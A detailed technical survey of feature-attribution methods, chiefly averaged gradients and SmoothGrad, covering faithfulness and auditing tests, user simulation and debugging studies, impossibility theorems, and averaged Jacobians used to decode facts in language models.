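All of these tests except ROAR compare the explanation with the network. A linear model can match a network closely and still describe the data poorly. *Faithful to What?* shows this for linear models fitted to a whole dataset instead of locally. In that paper, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear model to the network's predictions and another to the costs themselves.

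| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Linear copy against the network | 0.92 |
| Network against true costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear copy against true costs | 0.67 |

The copy accounted for 92% of the variance in the network's predictions, but it predicted actual costs less accurately than a linear model built without using the network.

The copy's score of 0.67 is suspiciously low, though. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same data, the gap between 0.78 and 0.67 would mean that most of the network's errors followed a linear pattern. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which is hard to believe for something as unpredictable as medical costs. More likely, the fits or the samples differed. The general point doesn't depend on this number, because a copy of a network also copies its mistakes.

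In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained the network to predict California house prices using districts in the middle 80% of the income range, and tested it on the rest as well. The linear copy predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle range, but more accurately in the richest tenth, where the network had become unreliable. The copy matched the network equally well in both groups, with an R² of about 0.65, so this measure did not reveal the change in the network's reliability.

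This is a reason not to treat the weights as facts about insurance or housing, but averaged gradients may still explain the network, since a faithful explanation should reproduce the network's errors.

### Checking explanations from outside

The tests so far assume that the tester can run the network on any input, but people who receive its decisions often can't. For example, a company that screens job applicants might give each one a decision and an explanation, and it has an incentive to make the explanations look fair. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether the applicants could catch false explanations by pooling their decisions and explanations.

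In this framework, an explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to agree with the company's model inside that region. An auditor sees a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation for each. To check one person's explanation, the auditor needs other people who fall inside its region, so as to count how often the simple classifier gets their decisions wrong. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations whose error rate exceeds some threshold.

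The difficulty of auditing depends on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the auditor needs a sample of roughly 1/λ people. With a substantially smaller sample, every auditing method has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method that works with a sample proportional to 1/λ, so the bound is nearly tight. If each region contains one person in a million, the auditor needs on the order of a million decisions.

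In high dimensions, a linear explanation may be accurate only over a very small region. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres of nearly equal radius, with one class on the middle sphere and the other on the inner and outer spheres. For any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere over a ball, either the explanation is wrong on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is about one point in 20,000 with 10 inputs and one in 10^47 with 100.

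This example is artificial, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not measure region sizes for real explanations. They argue that a SmoothGrad map is so specific to its image that its linear model would hardly work on any other photograph. That seems right when the neighbourhood is only as large as the added noise, since one photograph is very rarely a slightly noisy copy of another. An auditor who collected real photographs and their maps could then check almost none of the linear models against the network.

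The obstacle, however, is limited access to the model rather than high dimension itself. An auditor who can choose the inputs can add the noise, run the model and count how often the explanation disagrees with it. By standard sampling statistics, 1,000 such queries estimate one explanation's disagreement rate to within about three percentage points, regardless of the number of input dimensions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg likewise conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Even a successful audit would not prove an explanation honest, because an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead in other ways.

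### What a reported score should come with

An auditor also has to know which region an explanation is meant to cover, and can't tell this from a saliency map published without its σ. The ten-item checklist by Sarpong and Commey includes this and most of the other information a reader needs. For an averaged gradient, the checklist amounts to the following.

| Item | What to report for an averaged gradient |
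|---|---|
| Model and output | The network, and whether the slopes are of a logit or a probability |
| Features and display | Pixels or patches, and whether the map keeps signs or shows absolute values |
| Baseline | None for the map itself, but the replacement value if a test removes features |
| Perturbations | The noise distribution, σ, and the scale of the inputs |
| Sampling design | How the noisy copies were drawn |
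| Mathematical properties | For example, that the weights don't add up to the output |
| Approximation | The number of copies, the random seed and the sampling error |
| Randomisation check | Whether the map changes with random weights or random labels |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| Known failures | For example, saturation beyond the reach of the noise, or unrealistic inputs |

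The checklist covers how the explanation perturbs the input but not how the test does, and a test that uses the same perturbations favours the explanation. It also omits a reference score. One of Sarpong and Commey's worked examples reports an infidelity of 0.012, under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, for a model that predicts the probability that a borrower defaults. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.11 in the predicted change. If an explanation that gave every feature a weight of zero scored 0.013 on the same perturbations, 0.012 would be barely better, but if it scored 0.2, 0.012 would be very good.

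## Do these explanations help people predict or debug a model?

An explanation can match a network closely and still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers usually check usefulness with a simulation test. People study a model's decisions, some with explanations and some without, and then predict its output on new inputs. The explanations help if the people who saw them predict more accurately.

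Predicting a model's answer is a different task from getting the right answer. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of bird classifiers, notes that a participant can identify the bird correctly and still fail to predict the model's answer when the model is wrong. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, separates tasks about the image, such as finding a tumour, from tasks about what the AI is doing.

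### Predicting a classifier's next decision

The largest simulation test of SmoothGrad is by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online, and the results come from the 723 who passed their checks. Each person saw only one kind of map, or none, and went through these steps:

1. Study five images with the model's decision for each and, except in the baseline group, an explanation map.
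2. Predict the model's decisions on seven new images, without maps. Hiding the maps matters because a map might give away the decision.
3. Do both steps twice more.

In one task, the classifier separated huskies from wolves mainly by the background. In another, it classified leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The last task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. In the first and last tasks, half of the model's decisions were wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal.

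The table gives the average share of correct predictions over the three rounds. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer to highlight broad regions of an image. The control maps highlight eye-catching areas without using the classifier.

| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control maps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
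| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful of the six methods they tested. It was the only one with a statistically significant benefit in both the dog and leaf tasks, although Grad-CAM helped much more in the dog task. No method helped in the fox task. Averaging the gradients seems to have helped with the dogs but made no difference with the leaves.

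Their explanation for the foxes is that a map shows where to look but not what to look for. Knowing that the network uses the ears doesn't help if both species have similar ears. In support, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more similar.

They also found that a common faithfulness score, based on removing the top-ranked pixels, did not predict which maps would help people. Some of the highest-scoring methods were among the least useful. This doesn't show that accurate slopes are useless, because the score tests the ranking of pixels, and the participants tried to infer a rule from pictures rather than using the slopes as a linear model.

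### When people can read the weights

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, came closer to testing a local linear model itself. They showed students the five features LIME chose, their weights, the constant term and the predicted output. One of the models being explained used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted whether a film review was positive.

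The study included two kinds of test. In the forward test, students predicted the model's output on new inputs before and after seeing explanations of 16 other examples. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's decision, then predicted the decision for an altered version, once without an explanation of the original decision and once with one.

With both tests combined, LIME raised students' accuracy on the census table by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 9 points. On the film review text, the gain was 1.0 point, with a margin of nearly 10. LIME therefore helped with the census table, but the film review result is too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit. Only 32 students took part, some twice. Their ratings of the explanations did not detectably predict whether they answered correctly, so asking people whether an explanation is good may be a poor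 substitute for testing whether it helps them.

A local model can fail to predict the effect of a small edit. In one film review, replacing "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid" changed the classifier's prediction from positive to negative. LIME's linear model did not predict this change, because it had a constant of 0.91 and gave each of the original words a weight smaller than 0.04. However, LIME estimates the effect of removing words, so its weights did not cover the new ones.

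### Studies from 2026

Several recent simulation tests concern language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests language models' explanations of their own behaviour, using both people and language models as judges. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares such explanations with importance scores put into words. Language models are cheaper judges than people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that they can bypass the explanation. If a judge can work out the answer from the input alone, its accuracy reveals little about whether the explanation would help a person.

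In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from networks trained in three ways. They judged whether each map was sufficient to understand the network's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. They didn't predict any decisions, so the study measures satisfaction with the maps rather than understanding of the networks. The 2021 experiment is therefore still the best evidence on whether SmoothGrad helps people predict a model.

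### Finding planted faults

To test whether explanations help with debugging, researchers plant a fault and check whether the explanation reveals it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using images that placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified 97% of the backgrounds with no animal in them as the corresponding animal, so it had learned to rely on the background.

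The maps did highlight the backgrounds. On a scale where 1 means identical, SmoothGrad's maps had a visual similarity of 0.63 to an ideal map that marked only the background. The plain gradient scored 0.62, so averaging made almost no difference.

Mislabelled training images were harder to find. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and compared each mislabelled image's map with the same image's map from a network trained on the correct label. For every method, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps did little to show which labels were wrong.

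They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a dog-breed classifier and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. With SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal model, 2 for one that relied on backgrounds and 2 for one trained on wrong labels. But participants also saw the model's predictions, and relied mostly on them when rating the model trained on wrong labels. Everyone saw some kind of map, so the study can't separate the benefit of the maps from that of the predictions.

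In real debugging, nobody knows in advance what the fault is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The next table gives the visual similarity of SmoothGrad's maps in the experiments with the tag.

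| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and an ideal map of the tag | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Faulty and normal networks on untagged images | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

For knees and dogs, the maps matched the tag almost equally well whether or not the network relied on it. So a map that highlights a suspicious object is weak evidence that the network relies on that object. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background.

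The last row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the fault if no tag is present, but these low similarities mean the two networks' maps differed. The difference may not help an engineer, who has no fault-free network for comparison. Maps can also differ between two fault-free networks, as Ye and Farnia found for networks trained on different photographs.

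Another study, with 200 people, compared SmoothGrad with no explanation. Without explanations, the median rating of the faulty model was 4, whether or not the researchers had warned participants about possible false cues. With SmoothGrad, it was 3 in both groups, but the difference was statistically significant only for unwarned participants. So SmoothGrad made people somewhat less confident in the faulty model, but not enough to reject it. The only median below 3 came from warned participants who used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a user-chosen concept. Both studies collected ratings, so neither shows how often people identified the fault.

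Some later work is less pessimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a small white square to the top-left corner of every training image of a car. The peak of the gradient map fell on that corner in 96% of test images with the square and 56% of those without it. A gradient can reveal the cue even in an image that lacks it, because it measures how the model's output would change if the corner became brighter.

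Grad-CAM found the corner in 92% of the images without the square. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* planted a patch in pictures of sheep, but Grad-CAM's map of a misclassified image without the patch did not reveal it. The researchers found the patch by looking for the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The textbook's square may have been easier to detect because it was always in the same place.

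### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some explanations can be no better than guessing at basic questions, such as whether raising a feature raises the output. The main theorem applies to methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its mean output over a set of baseline inputs.
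- Linearity: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also requires some baseline inputs to lie outside the range of changes in question. The class of possible models must include models that have any given behaviour inside that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition when the behaviour inside the range is piecewise linear too.

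Suppose someone uses only the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has. By the theorem, the rates of correct answers for the two behaviours, each taken for the worst model in the class, add up to at most 1, which is the total that flipping a coin achieves.

For example, suppose two models each have one input, with baseline 0 and x = 3. Model A falls from 0 at x = 0 to −1 at x = 2, then rises with slope 1, reaching 0 at x = 3. Model B is the same graph upside down. By completeness, the score equals f(3) − f(0), which is 0 for both models, even though A rises between 2 and 4 and B falls.

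The averaged gradient does tell A and B apart. With σ = 0.5, it is 0.97 for A and −0.97 for B. The theorem doesn't apply to averaged gradients because, although they are linear in the sense above, they are not complete. For f(x) = 2x, the averaged gradient is always 2, but completeness with a baseline of 0 would require a score of 6 at x = 3. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore treat SmoothGrad as outside their theorem.

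*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) says the theorem shows that linear models can't accurately capture complex models. This is misleading, because the theorem doesn't cover the averaged gradient, which is a linear model.

### Averaged gradients can fail in a similar way

The theorem doesn't cover averaged gradients, but the same kind of construction shows that they can fail too. Suppose we want to know whether a function rises or falls within σ of the input. About 68% of the noise falls in that range, so a slope of 1 inside it and −2.15 outside averages to zero. Turning the graph upside down also gives zero, so the averaged gradient can't distinguish a function that rises in that range from one that falls. With no limit on how steep the model can be, averaged gradients are also no better than guessing in the worst case.

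Limiting how steep the model can be does help averaged gradients, though. If the question covers changes of up to 3σ, only 0.27% of the noise falls outside that range, and the slope there would have to be about −370 to cancel a slope of 1 inside it. Bilodeau and colleagues note that such a limit doesn't solve the problem for complete methods. In practice, σ should be small enough that nearly all the noise falls within the range of changes one wants to know about.

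This result fits the standard proposed in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) that an explanation must contain information about the function that the prediction alone does not. An averaged slope may not meet that standard unless the reader also knows something about how steep the network can be.

Another theorem does cover SmoothGrad. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that explanations which change continuously with the input can't always show people how to improve their outcome. Suppose someone wants to raise x². They should lower x if it is slightly below zero and raise it if it is slightly above. A continuous score must pass through zero in between, where it wrongly implies that changing x won't help. Smoothing makes the averaged gradient continuous, so the added stability comes with this limitation.

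*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on equally good models whose feature rankings differ, so it limits what a ranking can establish about the data more than how well it can explain one particular network.

### The theorems in practice

Worst-case models may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether they could use the scores to tell which direction of change raised the output and which features affected it unusually strongly.

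SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks for tabular data may be simpler, which would make their slopes more reliable.

SmoothGrad has a further disadvantage on images, because it changes every pixel at once while the test changes only one. The effects of single pixels may also have been too small to measure well. When the researchers tried changes below 1% of the range, numerical rounding sometimes left the output unchanged.

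They recommend running the model on the changed inputs instead. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and we want to know whether a change of up to 0.05 in one feature can move the output by 0.01. By their formula, five random queries have a 92% chance of detecting such a feature. Testing ten features jointly takes roughly 20,000 queries, so the approach works best for narrow questions.

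### Are these tests fair to a local model?

A defender of averaged gradients could reply that many of these tests involve distant inputs, which a local model isn't meant to describe. That is a good answer to the fox experiment. A local model of one photograph rarely applies to another, so the failure there is not evidence that the slopes were wrong.

The reply is less convincing when people edit the input that the explanation describes. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) discusses an experiment by Arora and colleagues in which people edited hotel reviews to make a language model less confident. Local explanations from LIME and Integrated Gradients didn't help them, but a single linear model trained on the language model's predictions helped significantly.

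If replacing a word also takes the input outside the neighbourhood, as one could say of the film review, then the neighbourhood leaves out most of the edits that people want to make. An X-ray with a hospital tag is likewise far from the same X-ray without one, and an engineer needs to know the effect of adding the tag. The reply is therefore a better defence of the faithfulness of local explanations than of their usefulness. It also doesn't explain the poor results on images when Bilodeau and colleagues changed a single pixel.

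Participants in these experiments were never shown an image's averaged gradient and asked how a small change to that image would affect the output. That would be the fairest test, but anyone with access to the network could answer more reliably by running it on the changed image.

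## Can an averaged Jacobian stand in for part of a language model?

For images, researchers average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. This doesn't work for text, because no word is a slightly noisy version of "France". For language models, they instead average Jacobians over real examples, where each Jacobian describes how a small change in one vector inside the model affects another.

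### The residual stream

A transformer keeps a vector for each token in the text and updates it layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it instead of replacing it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the layer's Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of what it adds (*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, 2026). A change to the vector therefore carries through a layer even if what the layer adds stays the same.

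One could add Gaussian noise to these vectors, since they are continuous. However, they have no scale like the 256 grey levels for judging whether the noise is small, and most noisy vectors would be unlike any that the model produces from text. Averaging over the vectors for France, Japan and Egypt avoids both problems. But the averaged gradient is guaranteed to be the best linear fit only when the neighbourhood is Gaussian, so this approach loses that guarantee.

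### One matrix for most of the layers

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map could replace most of a model's layers for one kind of question. A relation links a subject, such as a country, to an object, such as its capital. They call their map a linear relational embedding and build it as follows:

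1. Pick eight subject-object pairs, such as France and Paris.
2. For each pair, write a prompt that asks for the object, with the other seven pairs in front as solved examples.
3. Run the model. Record s, the vector at the subject's last token after a chosen layer, and o, the final-layer vector from which the model reads its answer.
4. Compute the Jacobian J of o with respect to s. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, both vectors have 4,096 entries, so J has about 17 million.
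5. Average the eight Jacobians to get a matrix W, and average the eight values of o − Js to get a constant vector b.

For a new subject, the map predicts the final vector as

o ≈ βWs + b

and the model's own last step turns this into a word. With β = 1, the formula is the average of eight first-order Taylor approximations, each taken around a different subject. For capitals, Hernandez and colleagues read s after layer 3 of GPT-J's 28, so the map skips nearly the whole model.

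### Why the slope needs scaling up

The factor β is included because W alone underestimates how much the output changes between subjects. Hernandez and colleagues chose 2.25 for GPT-J. With β = 0, the map gives every subject the same answer, and this matched the model's answer 17% of the time on average across relations. The match rate rose to 43% with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25.

They also measured the shortfall directly. The average slope along the straight line between two subjects' vectors gives the exact change in output, for the same reason that Integrated Gradients attributions sum to the change in output. Along such lines, the output changed 2.5 times as fast as W predicted for athletes and their sports, and 4.2 times as fast for capitals.

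The S-shaped function tanh(x) shows how this can happen. It rises from −1 to 1, steeply in the middle and gently at the ends. Suppose two subjects are at x = −1.5 and x = 1.5. The slope is 0.18 at both points, so the average is also 0.18, but the line joining the two points on the curve has a slope of 0.60. Adding more subjects at the two ends wouldn't help, because none of them would be on the steep part. Averaging over Gaussian noise around x = 0 with σ = 1.5 would include many points on the steep part and give a slope of 0.46.

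Jacobians can be quite accurate for small changes within a single layer, where *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports errors of about 5%. The distance between two countries' vectors is much larger than those changes, and the map has to cross many layers.

Hernandez and colleagues justified averaging by assuming that the slopes of the nonlinear part cancel out across subjects. If the slopes did cancel, β would be 1. They attribute the shortfall to the model's normalisation steps, which discard a vector's size. Erramilli's gradients instead predicted changes that were too large, so a single-point slope can be wrong in either direction.

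### Which relations worked

The 2023 tests covered 47 relations and about 11,000 facts, including general knowledge, word forms and stereotypes such as the gender people associate with an occupation. Hernandez and colleagues kept only the facts that the model got right, which for GPT-J was about half. They then measured how often the map's top word matched the model's, a rate they call faithfulness. Faithfulness exceeded 60% in 48% of the relations. The table shows selected results for GPT-J and the success rate of an editing test described below.

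| Relation | Possible answers | Map matches model | Edit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Occupation to gender | 2 | 98% | 100% |
| Country to capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Country to currency | 23 | 58% | 98% |
| Star to constellation | 31 | 41% | 27% |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

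Some scores are less impressive than others, since always guessing the more common of two genders is right at least half the time. Only the first token of each answer counts, which also raises the score when many answers begin with "University". The map did worst when the answers were names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model can't encode so many possible answers linearly at a single layer.

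How well the map worked also depended on the layer. For athletes and their sports, it worked at layers 7 through 17 and then failed abruptly. When the prompt listed only names and sports, with no words between them, it kept working in later layers. This is possibly because the later layers discard facts about the athlete at the position of the athlete's name to make room for predicting the next word.

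These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the pattern also appears in a newer model. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports a match rate of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for people's fathers in OLMo-3-7B, which was released in 2025.

### Editing an answer through the map

A map could match the model's answers without reflecting anything the model uses. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues ran the map backwards. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet, they took the final vector o′ from a guitarist's prompt and changed the subject's vector by

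Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is an approximate inverse of W that keeps only the directions in which W has a strong effect, because a full inverse would greatly amplify noise in the other directions. They added Δs to the vector for Miles Davis and ran the rest of the model normally. They counted the edit as a success if "guitar" became the top prediction.

On average, edits succeeded in 81% of cases. For the relations examined layer by layer, they worked about as well as swapping in the guitarist's own vector. This is good evidence that the model uses the information in these directions. It is weaker evidence that the map is accurate, because the edit formula leaves out β. The map with β = 2.25 implies an edit less than half as large, but Hernandez and colleagues found that edits had to be bigger to work well.

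Across relations, the match rate and the edit success rate had a correlation of 0.84. This figure is inflated because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the form of W† for each relation to make edits succeed, and chose β to make the two measures agree. With β = 1 the correlation was 0.58, and choosing the settings for the best match rate rather than for edit success lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74. Some of the correlation probably also reflects the number of possible answers, since relations with hundreds of answers tended to do badly on both tests.

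### Word forms need only the matrix

In *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, Xia and Kalita (2025) separated the contributions of the matrix and the constant, using word pairs designed for testing analogies. The pairs covered grammar, word meanings and general knowledge. The results below are for GPT-J.

| Relations | Matrix alone | Matrix and constant |
|---|---|---|
| Word forms, such as plurals (14 relations) | 90% | 95% |
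| All others | 40% | 61% |

Ws is nearly enough for word forms. This makes sense if the answer is mostly the subject with a small change, as with "cat" and "cats". Adding a fixed vector without multiplying by W did not reproduce word forms.

The constant matters more for object colours than for plurals, because many objects share a few colours and the constant can favour those colours for every object. In tests of Llama-7B in several languages, the matrix alone got 19% of colours right, and the full map, which adds the constant, got 70%. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the scores were 56% and 68%.

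Xia and Kalita used β = 7 on the same GPT-J model for which Hernandez and colleagues used 2.25, so the right β depends on the data as well as the model. Xia and Kalita did not test edits. The advantage of word forms also appears without Jacobians. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, 2026) fitted linear maps to word vectors from three models and found almost no error for word forms, but much larger errors for word meanings and general knowledge.

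### Common facts, and failures of the method

How often a fact appears in the training text is another good predictor of success. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often subjects and objects occurred together in the training data of the OLMo models. The average count for a relation correlated at 0.82 with the success of edits. In OLMo-7B, edits nearly always worked once the average passed about 1,000, whether the model reached that count early or late in training. The smaller OLMo-1B needed about 4,000.

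A model can also recall facts accurately when the method finds no good map for them. OLMo-7B gave the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits worked for only 44%. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average in the training data.

When the averaged Jacobian fails, the relation may still be linear. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict a model's answers to questions about a sentence from the sentence's vector alone. The classifier reproduced the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B well for two questions, one about the sentence's tense and one about whether it was true. The averaged Jacobian came close only on the question about truth.

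The comparison is uneven because the classifier learned from thousands of sentences and the Jacobian map used a handful. When Hernandez and colleagues gave linear regression the same eight examples as their method, the regression did worse. As with images, slopes carry more information per example than outputs do, so Jacobians have the advantage when examples are scarce. Training can work better when there are many examples, partly because it fits the differences between subjects directly and doesn't depend on slopes at single points.

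### Predicting success without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues, writing in October 2026, argue that success depends mainly on how readily the subject evokes the answer. They tested this with a tool they call the entity lens, which never sees the relation. It adapts the Jacobian lens, which averages Jacobians over a whole corpus. For a country, the entity lens works as follows:

1. Put the country in the neutral prompt "… is known for" and record its vector s at a middle layer.
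2. Do the same for eight other countries, with vectors sᵢ, and compute the Jacobian Jᵢ at each of them.
3. Average Jᵢ(s − sᵢ) over the eight countries and turn the result into a ranking of all the words in the vocabulary.
4. Find the rank of the answer that the model gives when asked about, say, the country's capital.

A relation scores well if the model's answers typically rank near the top. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the match rate of the relation's own linear map. The correlation rose slightly when Rohweder and colleagues controlled for how many subjects share each answer and how common the answer words are. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject, such as people.

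The result is less reliable in other models. Across seven models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.74 in OLMo-3-7B. In GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, a simpler method that converts the subject's vector directly into words, without a Jacobian, predicted success better. The correlation also depends on the prompt. In Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.34 to 0.66 when the researchers added a blank line at the start of the prompt to correct unusually large vectors.

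The lens also fails in predictable places. Nobody is "known for" their gender, but maps from names to genders work better than the lens predicts because they only have to choose between two answers. Maps to fathers, mothers and chief executives do even worse than it predicts. Within a single relation, the lens only weakly predicts which facts the map gets right (median correlation 0.24). Rohweder and colleagues blame this partly on the data. The lens associated the actor Barry Sobel with the words "Jewish" and "Holocaust", apparently because the model confused him with a rabbi named Henry Sobel.

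### Does the map describe how the model computes a relation?

Hernandez and colleagues presented their map as an approximation of the procedure a model uses to get from a subject to an answer. If that is right, the matrix for capitals should contain something specific to capitals. Rohweder and colleagues tested this by swapping matrices between relations. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they asked about the capital and the largest city, keeping the constant for one question but using the matrix from the other. They did the same for 24 athletes, with questions about their sport and playing position. The table shows how many answers were correct.

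| Question | Original map | Matrix from the paired question | Matrix from "is known for" | Constant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position (24) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

With the constant for capitals, the matrix for largest cities produced as many capitals as the matrix for capitals did. The constant therefore accounts for much of the difference between the answers to the two questions. Suppose that for Australia the matrix adds 5 points to Sydney and 4 to Canberra, and the constant for capitals adds 2 to every capital city. Canberra then wins with 6 points, although the matrix alone would rank Sydney first and the constant alone would score all capitals equally.

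The matrices are not completely interchangeable, however. A matrix from a question about currencies gave only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. The matrices for capitals and largest cities may work in each other's place because both questions ask for cities.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion using trained maps instead of averaged Jacobians. They applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. A map trained to link occupations with genders was better at linking personality traits with genders than the map trained to do that. They conclude that such maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than particular relations.

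*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a linear map could work and still leave out an important step. In this theory, the vector for France contains a sum of terms for its capital, currency, language and so on, and a small network uses the question to select one of them. Once the question is fixed, the selection is fixed too, and the rest of the computation can be linear. An averaged Jacobian would capture the rest but not how the word "capital" caused the selection. Golden's exact rewriting of transformers also leaves out this step.

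Ravfogel and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in one-layer transformers trained on random facts. When they froze the selecting network and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded new facts, the network retrieved many of those facts without retraining. In five large language models, they showed only that linear classifiers can recover many facts from subjects' vectors, which doesn't establish that the models retrieve facts this way.

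One of the 2023 experiments also fits this account. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then asked it to complete the sentence a third time. Across nearly 12,000 such prompts, the model's top prediction was the true answer 2% of the time, while the linear map, applied to the subject's vector, gave the true answer 54% of the time. The map often recovered a fact stored in the vector even when the model predicted something else.

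So the evidence supports a narrower claim, that for common facts with a limited set of answers, the subject's vector already contains the answer in a form that a linear map can read. The editing tests show that the model uses that information. The map doesn't capture how the question selects one fact among many.

Swapping the matrices for the father and mother relations would better test whether a matrix is specific to its relation, because the two relations share 748 subjects and both have people's names as answers. But each map matches the model only 7% of the time, which leaves too few correct answers for the swap to reveal anything.

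## What does a Jacobian averaged over a whole corpus reveal?

Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians over eight examples of one relation, such as countries and their capitals. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) averaged Jacobians over a large sample of ordinary text. This gives one matrix per layer, which can turn any residual-stream vector at that layer into a ranked list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens, and developed it at Anthropic on its Claude models.

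### From a hidden vector to a list of words

Write hₜ for the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and token position t, and zₛ for the final vector at position s. Information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so hₜ can affect zₛ only if s is t or later. The lens matrix is

J = E[∂zₛ/∂hₜ]

where the average covers every position t, every s from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. One such prompt contains 8,256 pairs of positions, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them. Most of the average therefore concerns words that come later in the text.

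To read a vector h:

1. Multiply it by J, which estimates its typical effect on the final vectors.
2. Apply the model's own last steps, normalisation and the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Sort the tokens by score.

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J gives one direction per token, called a lens vector. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the dot product of h with its lens vector.

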